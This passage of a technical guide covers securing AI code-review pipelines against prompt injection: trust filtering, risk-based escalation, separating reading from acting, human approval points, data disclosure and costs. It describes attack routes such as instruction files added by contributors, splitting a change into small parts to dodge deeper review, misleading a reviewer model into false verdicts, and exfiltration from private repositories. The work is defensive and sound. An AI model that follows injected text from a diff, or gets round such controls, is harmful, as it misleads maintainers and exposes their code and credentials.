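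A finer approach is to filter individual items by how much the maintainers trust them. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which GitHub says are now generally available, can do this. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of trust.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private repository |
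| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and new users with no history |
| Blocked | Content from accounts the maintainers have blocked |

Maintainers choose a minimum level, and the filter removes anything below it before it reaches the agent. They can raise a single issue or pull request to "approved" with a label or an emoji reaction, and a maintainer's thumbs-down overrides both.

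GitHub Next recommends the "merged" level for code review agents. That level suits an agent that examines existing code, but it would hide a new pull request from the agent reviewing it. For outsiders' changes, it makes more sense to give the model the new diff, marked as untrusted, and take everything else from merged files. The model can then look up what calls `open_file`, but it doesn't read strangers' comments, and the software doesn't load an instruction file that the pull request adds.

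The filter covers the two tools an agent normally uses to read GitHub, so it may miss files that the workflow has already downloaded. It also checks accounts rather than text, so it treats an attacker using a maintainer's stolen account as "approved". It treats everything in a private repository the same way, even a stranger's message that an employee has pasted into an issue.

Maintainers can also lift the default block on forks for organisations they name. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, the software recognises a fork by its permanent repository number, so renaming a repository doesn't affect the check.

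### Starting with a cheap review

Most changes don't need an expensive review. GitHub's *Copilot code review effort levels are generally available* (2026) announced a "Lite" setting for simple changes and a "Balanced" one for complex or security-sensitive code. The software company VirtusLab has published a design that makes this choice automatically for each pull request.

In VirtusLab's design, linters and scanners run first. A small model then reads the diff with about 50 lines around each change, along with the title, the author's name and a summary of the scanners' findings. It reports at most five problems. A more capable model may also review the change, depending on a risk rating that takes into account test coverage (the share of the code that the tests run).

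| Risk | Rule | Deeper review | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small diff, ordinary files, stable coverage | None | $0.01–0.05 |
| Medium | A sensitive file, signs of AI-written code, or coverage down by more than 5% | Standard | $0.10–0.50 |
| High | A critical file, or a large diff that touches a sensitive file | Full | $0.50–2.00 |
| Critical | A critical file, a large diff and a drop in coverage | Full, and a senior person must review | $0.50–2.00 |

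The rating depends mostly on facts a script can check, because a model may rate the same pull request differently each time. VirtusLab reports that Claude Sonnet's results had a correlation of 0.85 across five identical runs, but 0.53 for subjective qualities such as maintainability.

Fixed rules also limit what an attacker can gain by misleading the small model. In the published rules, the model contributes only the flag for AI-written code, which can raise the rating but not lower it. Any escalating pipeline should likewise let a small model increase scrutiny of a change but not exempt the change from it.

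However, a large change to ordinary files with stable coverage doesn't fit any of the rules' four ratings. A script needs a default for such cases, and the safe default is the deeper review.

The list of sensitive files matters most for small changes. If the maintainers have marked `server.py` as critical, the one-line change to the path check gets a full review. Otherwise the change probably counts as low risk, and only the small model reads it, without seeing the deployment script.

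An attacker can also try to stay below the threshold by splitting a change into small parts. A project can respond by giving a random sample of low-risk changes the full review. With a 10% sample, an attacker who needs five small pull requests has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one getting the full review. The sample also lets the team estimate how many problems the lighter review misses.

Escalation can save a lot of money. Take an invented mix of 700 low-risk, 200 medium-risk and 100 high-risk pull requests. Using the midpoints of VirtusLab's estimates, the reviews would cost

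700 × $0.03 + 200 × $0.30 + 100 × $1.25 = $206,

compared with $1,250 if all 1,000 got the full review. Commercial reviews may cost more. GitHub estimates that a Copilot review uses $0.05–1 of AI credits at the Lite setting and $0.25–5 at Balanced, and VirtusLab puts Anthropic's hosted reviewer at $15–25 per pull request.

For the riskiest changes, a team can spend the savings on a second model or another check. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reports that combining two models, at $3 per pull request, raised the share of critical bugs Copilot caught in a benchmark from 61.3% to 66.2%. Combining different kinds of check may add more. Gong and colleagues tested four defences without a known exploit. Each caught at most 23 of the 33 code-revision attacks, but they caught 30 between them. Using all four would have cost about $251, or $7.60 per vulnerability. Gong and colleagues tested each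 defence separately, so an attacker who adapted to the combination might do better or worse than these figures suggest.

### Separating reading from acting

A pipeline can give a model the full diff without giving it credentials or the power to change anything. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can mislead the model. They argue that once a model has read untrusted text, the system around it should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to do this, and all have a fairly direct use in code review except the one in which the model writes a program to process the untrusted data.

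| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Choosing between a standard and a deep review |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Deciding from the file types which checks to run |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one item and return a restricted answer, which a script or another model combines | One model per changed file |
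| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a model with tools never sees it | One model reads the diff; another opens tickets or requests tests |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text once it has served its purpose | Turning the title into a category, then removing the title |

These patterns limit what a reviewer can find. A fixed plan stops the diff from steering the agent to other files, but a good reviewer often has to read the diff before choosing which file to open. Isolated models can't easily find a bug that involves several files. A script can partly solve this by searching the merged code for every function the diff changes and giving the results to the model, which then needs no tools of its own.

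Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the dual-LLM pattern to a programming agent. A model without tools reads outside code and describes the functions it offers in a strict format, with names limited to, say, 30 characters. That helps an agent use the code, but a reviewer can't find a faulty path check in a list of function names. In code review, the isolated model has to review the code itself and pass on its findings.

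The patterns also protect actions much better than verdicts. In a case study about screening job applications, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues process each CV in isolation, so a dishonest applicant can't damage the other candidates but can still raise their own ranking. That is a limited success for a job applicant, but someone submitting a vulnerable pull request may need only a good verdict on their own change.

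### How GitHub separates the jobs

Agentic Workflows put a version of this separation into practice. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run has these steps:

1. The software checks who started the workflow and cleans the title, description and comments. It turns HTML tags into plain text, removes links to unknown sites and limits the length to 0.5 MB or 65,000 lines.
2. The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only access. A firewall controls which websites it can reach.
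3. The agent writes the comments or changes it wants to make to a file.
4. A second agent, without write access, checks that file for leaked secrets and malicious code, and returns only a pass or a fail.
5. If the result is a pass, separate jobs with write access carry out the permitted actions.

According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the maintainers decide which kinds of action the agent may request and how many, such as three pull requests per run. The agent never holds the key for its model. It sends its model requests to a proxy, a separate program that adds the key and forwards them. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't reliably tell the agent apart from other code in the same container, so hostile code there might still run up the owner's bill.

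The second agent is the weaker part of the design, because it is also a language model and reads text that an attacker may have influenced. Maintainers can add ordinary scanners to this step. A team that wants firmer protection should rely mainly on limiting what the agents can access and do, since those limits work even if both agents follow the attacker's instructions.

Levi's attack, in which an outsider obtained data from private repositories, shows that read access can be dangerous even when the agent can't write directly. GitHub Next says the software tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet stop it from leaving. The agent should therefore have access only to the repository under review.

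### An example: the freeCodeCamp pipeline

A tutorial from the programming site freeCodeCamp describes a simpler reviewer in the diff tier. A script downloads the diff, removes text that looks like a password, and sends the first 4,000 characters of what remains to Claude. Claude must return JSON with a verdict of pass, warn or fail, a summary, and a list of findings. The script checks the answer's structure and posts it as a comment, and a person decides whether to merge.

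The design has two important strengths. Claude has no tools, so text in the diff can't make it read a key from the machine. The script also reports a failure if the answer has the wrong structure, whereas a careless script might treat a missing answer as a clean review.

The 4,000-character limit undermines this caution. It covers roughly 100 lines, and the prompt includes no warning that the diff may be incomplete. The model can therefore return a "pass" when the vulnerability comes after the cutoff. When a diff exceeds the limit, the script should return "not fully reviewed" or split the diff and review every part.

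The JSON format limits only the verdict and severity to fixed lists. The summary, evidence and recommendations can contain any text, so an attacker who misleads the model could still make it post a persuasive false explanation under the project's name.

A stricter version would accept only values that a script can check. For the file server, the model could return the category "path check", file 1, line 9 and severity "high". The script would confirm that line 9 is part of the change and post the maintainers' standard text for that category. But the contributor wouldn't learn why a neighbouring folder matters. If the model can't access anything private and no other agent reads its comments, free text with the links removed is probably acceptable, because the worst it can do is mislead a reader.

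The most serious weakness is that one job holds both the model key and a token that can write comments, and also installs packages and runs the reviewer script from a copy of the project that includes the contributor's changes. Someone who can push a branch to the repository could therefore change the script. For a pull request from a fork, GitHub withholds the key, so the script stops with an error.

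Splitting the job in two solves both problems. A reading job would run the maintainers' version of the script, fetch the diff as plain data through GitHub's API, and have the model key but no write access. A posting job would have the write token, check the model's answer and never call a model. Neither job would download or run the contributor's code, so the maintainers could use `pull_request_target` to review changes from forks without breaking GitHub's rule for that trigger.

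### Human approval at three points

A person can approve a pull request before the model runs, before its comments appear, or before the merge. Each approval prevents different harm.

| Point of approval | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model runs | Injection, stolen keys and wasted money, if the person rejects the pull request | Anything the person overlooks |
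| Before the comments appear | Leaks and false statements in the comments, and detailed feedback to an attacker | Theft by another route during the run |
| Before the merge | Vulnerable code entering the project | Harm the agent has already done |

Approval before the run should apply to a single commit. Otherwise, a contributor can submit something harmless, wait for approval and then replace it. At this point, the approver only needs to look for new instruction files, changes to workflows, and text that addresses the model.

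Requiring approval before the comments appear has a serious drawback, because it delays the quick feedback that makes AI review attractive to honest contributors. Approval makes most sense when the model has read something private. A pipeline that has removed the credentials can usually skip it for an ordinary public pull request.

Human approval before the merge protects against a wrong verdict only if the person doesn't just copy it. There is little direct evidence on how often people do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research in which experts often ignored useful advice from algorithms, while non-experts often relied too much on such advice. They also warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

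VirtusLab describes a team that automatically dismissed all of CodeRabbit's comments after about ten days, because each pull request got 8–20 of them. VirtusLab gives no source for the story, but a review could plausibly become useless this way. To avoid this, VirtusLab's design limits the number of comments and lets the model report nothing. However, the limit could hide an attacker's vulnerability if it ranked sixth in importance. It might be better to show the top five findings and keep the rest in a list that people can open.

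A team can measure how much its human reviewers rely on the AI. It could prepare some faulty changes, show half of the reviewers a false "no problems found" from the AI, and compare how many faults each group catches. For sensitive files, it could also have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

Some projects may be removing human approval without intending to. Since September 2026, every Copilot review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The assessment has no formal effect unless administrators turn approvals on, in which case Copilot's approval counts towards the number the project requires. If the project requires only one, a second person may never look at the change.

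Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels an earlier approval. Documentation seems a natural place to start. However, `AGENTS.md`, `REVIEW.md` and similar files look like documentation but control later reviews, so the permitted paths should exclude them.

### What leaves the organisation at each tier

Unless a team runs the model on its own machines, everything the model reads goes to another company. The higher tiers send more text, but the lower tiers can also reveal sensitive information.

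| Tier | What the provider receives | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Rules, file paths and line numbers | A list of unfixed flaws and where to find them |
| Metadata | File names, sizes, titles and contributor history | A coming security fix, an unreleased product, who works on what |
| Diff | Changed lines and their neighbours | Source code and passwords |
| Repository | Any file the agent opens | The rest of the source code, internal documents, and customer data in test files |

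A scanner report on private code may be more useful to an attacker than an average diff, because it already lists the weak points. Clouatre's example increases this risk by scanning the whole project each time. Sending only new findings, rebuilt from permitted fields, reveals much less.

File names can reveal a security fix before users have installed it. If a private branch changes `login.py` and a test for expired sessions, an outsider who sees the file names can guess where the flaw is. Projects often prepare such fixes in private, and may want to leave the AI reviewer out unless they trust its provider with the secret.

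A diff can contain a password even when the author is deleting it from the code, because diffs show removed lines. The password also remains in the project's history, so the team has to replace it anyway.

Pattern-based redaction catches only some of these. The freeCodeCamp script matches words such as "password" or "token" followed by a value in quotation marks. It would miss an unquoted password in a settings file, or one inside a database address. It would also replace an ordinary name such as `api_client`, which hides harmless code from the reviewer. A dedicated secret scanner is better, but it has to run before the model. The final check in Agentic Workflows scans the agent's output for secrets, after the provider has already received the input.

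A team should check its contract for how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, whether it trains on them, who can read them, and whether different rules apply when it suspects misuse. A hosted reviewer may pass the text to a separate model provider, so the team has to check both companies' terms. The project itself sets the rules for the copies in workflow logs and saved reports.

A public project has little to lose from disclosure, since anyone can already read its code. Its main concern is prompt injection by strangers. A company with private code receives fewer changes from strangers but has more to lose from disclosure, so it may need a different tier.

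### A cost calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the benefits and risks of the tiers compare. Suppose that each year a project has 50 defects that cost $4,000 each, and attackers target its reviewer five times.

| Tier | Share of defects caught | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 2% | 0% |
| Metadata | 5% | 2% |
| Diff | 30% | 20% |

The yearly value of a tier is the money saved on defects minus the expected loss from attacks:

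value = 50 × share caught × $4,000 − 5 × share of attacks that succeed × loss per attack.

If the reviewer holds powerful credentials, a successful attack might cost $1 million. If the project removes them, the loss might fall to $50,000.

| Tier | Saved on defects | Successful attacks a year | Value with a $1 million loss | Value with a $50,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | $4,000 | 0 | +$4,000 | +$4,000 |
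| Metadata | $10,000 | 0.1 | −$90,000 | +$5,000 |
| Diff | $60,000 | 1 | −$940,000 | +$10,000 |

When the credentials are in place, only the tool-output tier is worth using. Without them, the diff is the best choice, even though the model sees exactly the same text. With these numbers, the diff is best if an attack costs less than about $55,600, and tool output is best if it costs more than $60,000. Metadata is best only in the narrow range between them, which suggests that it is more useful for deciding how deeply to review a change than as a tier of its own.

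The result for tool output depends on an attack success rate of zero. With a $1 million loss, a rate of 0.08% would cancel the $4,000 benefit. An unfiltered report, or an agent that loads the contributor's instruction files, could easily push the rate above that.

The number of attacks matters just as much. With a $1 million loss and one attack every ten years, the diff would be worth $60,000 − 0.1 × 20% × $1 million = $40,000 a year. A private team of trusted people may be attacked this rarely. But a small company might not survive a $1 million loss, so it may reasonably prefer a safer tier with a lower average value.

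The loss should include only harm that the reviewer causes. A stolen key counts in full, but a missed vulnerability counts only if people would have caught it without the AI, as when a clean report leads them to read the code less carefully. The calculation leaves out the price of the reviews and the time people spend on false alarms. At 5,000 pull requests a year, a review that costs $2 would cancel the diff's $10,000 advantage over having no reviewer, which is a good reason to escalate only when a change needs it.

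### Which design fits which project?

The table applies these considerations to common situations. If several rows fit, the project should use the strictest approval among them.

| Situation | What the model reads | What the model can do | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team can't separate the model from credentials | New tool findings, rebuilt from permitted fields | Return text, without tools | Before the run and before the merge |
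| Public project with outside contributors | The diff as plain data, and related code from merged files | Return findings that a separate job checks and posts | Before the merge |
| Private project with a trusted team | The diff and the repository | Read this repository only, without holding any keys | Before the merge |
| Small change to ordinary files | Tool findings and the diff, with a cheap model; a deeper review for a random sample | The same as for the project's other changes | Before the merge |
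| Change to sensitive code, workflows or instruction files | The diff and merged files, with a capable model and a root-cause check | The same, with instructions from the base branch | By a person who knows the code; an AI approval doesn't count |
| Code or findings that must stay inside the organisation | Any tier, with a model on the organisation's own machines | The same, with no outside connections | Before the merge |
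| Nobody has time to read the model's reports | Nothing; linters and tests run without a model | Nothing | Before the merge |
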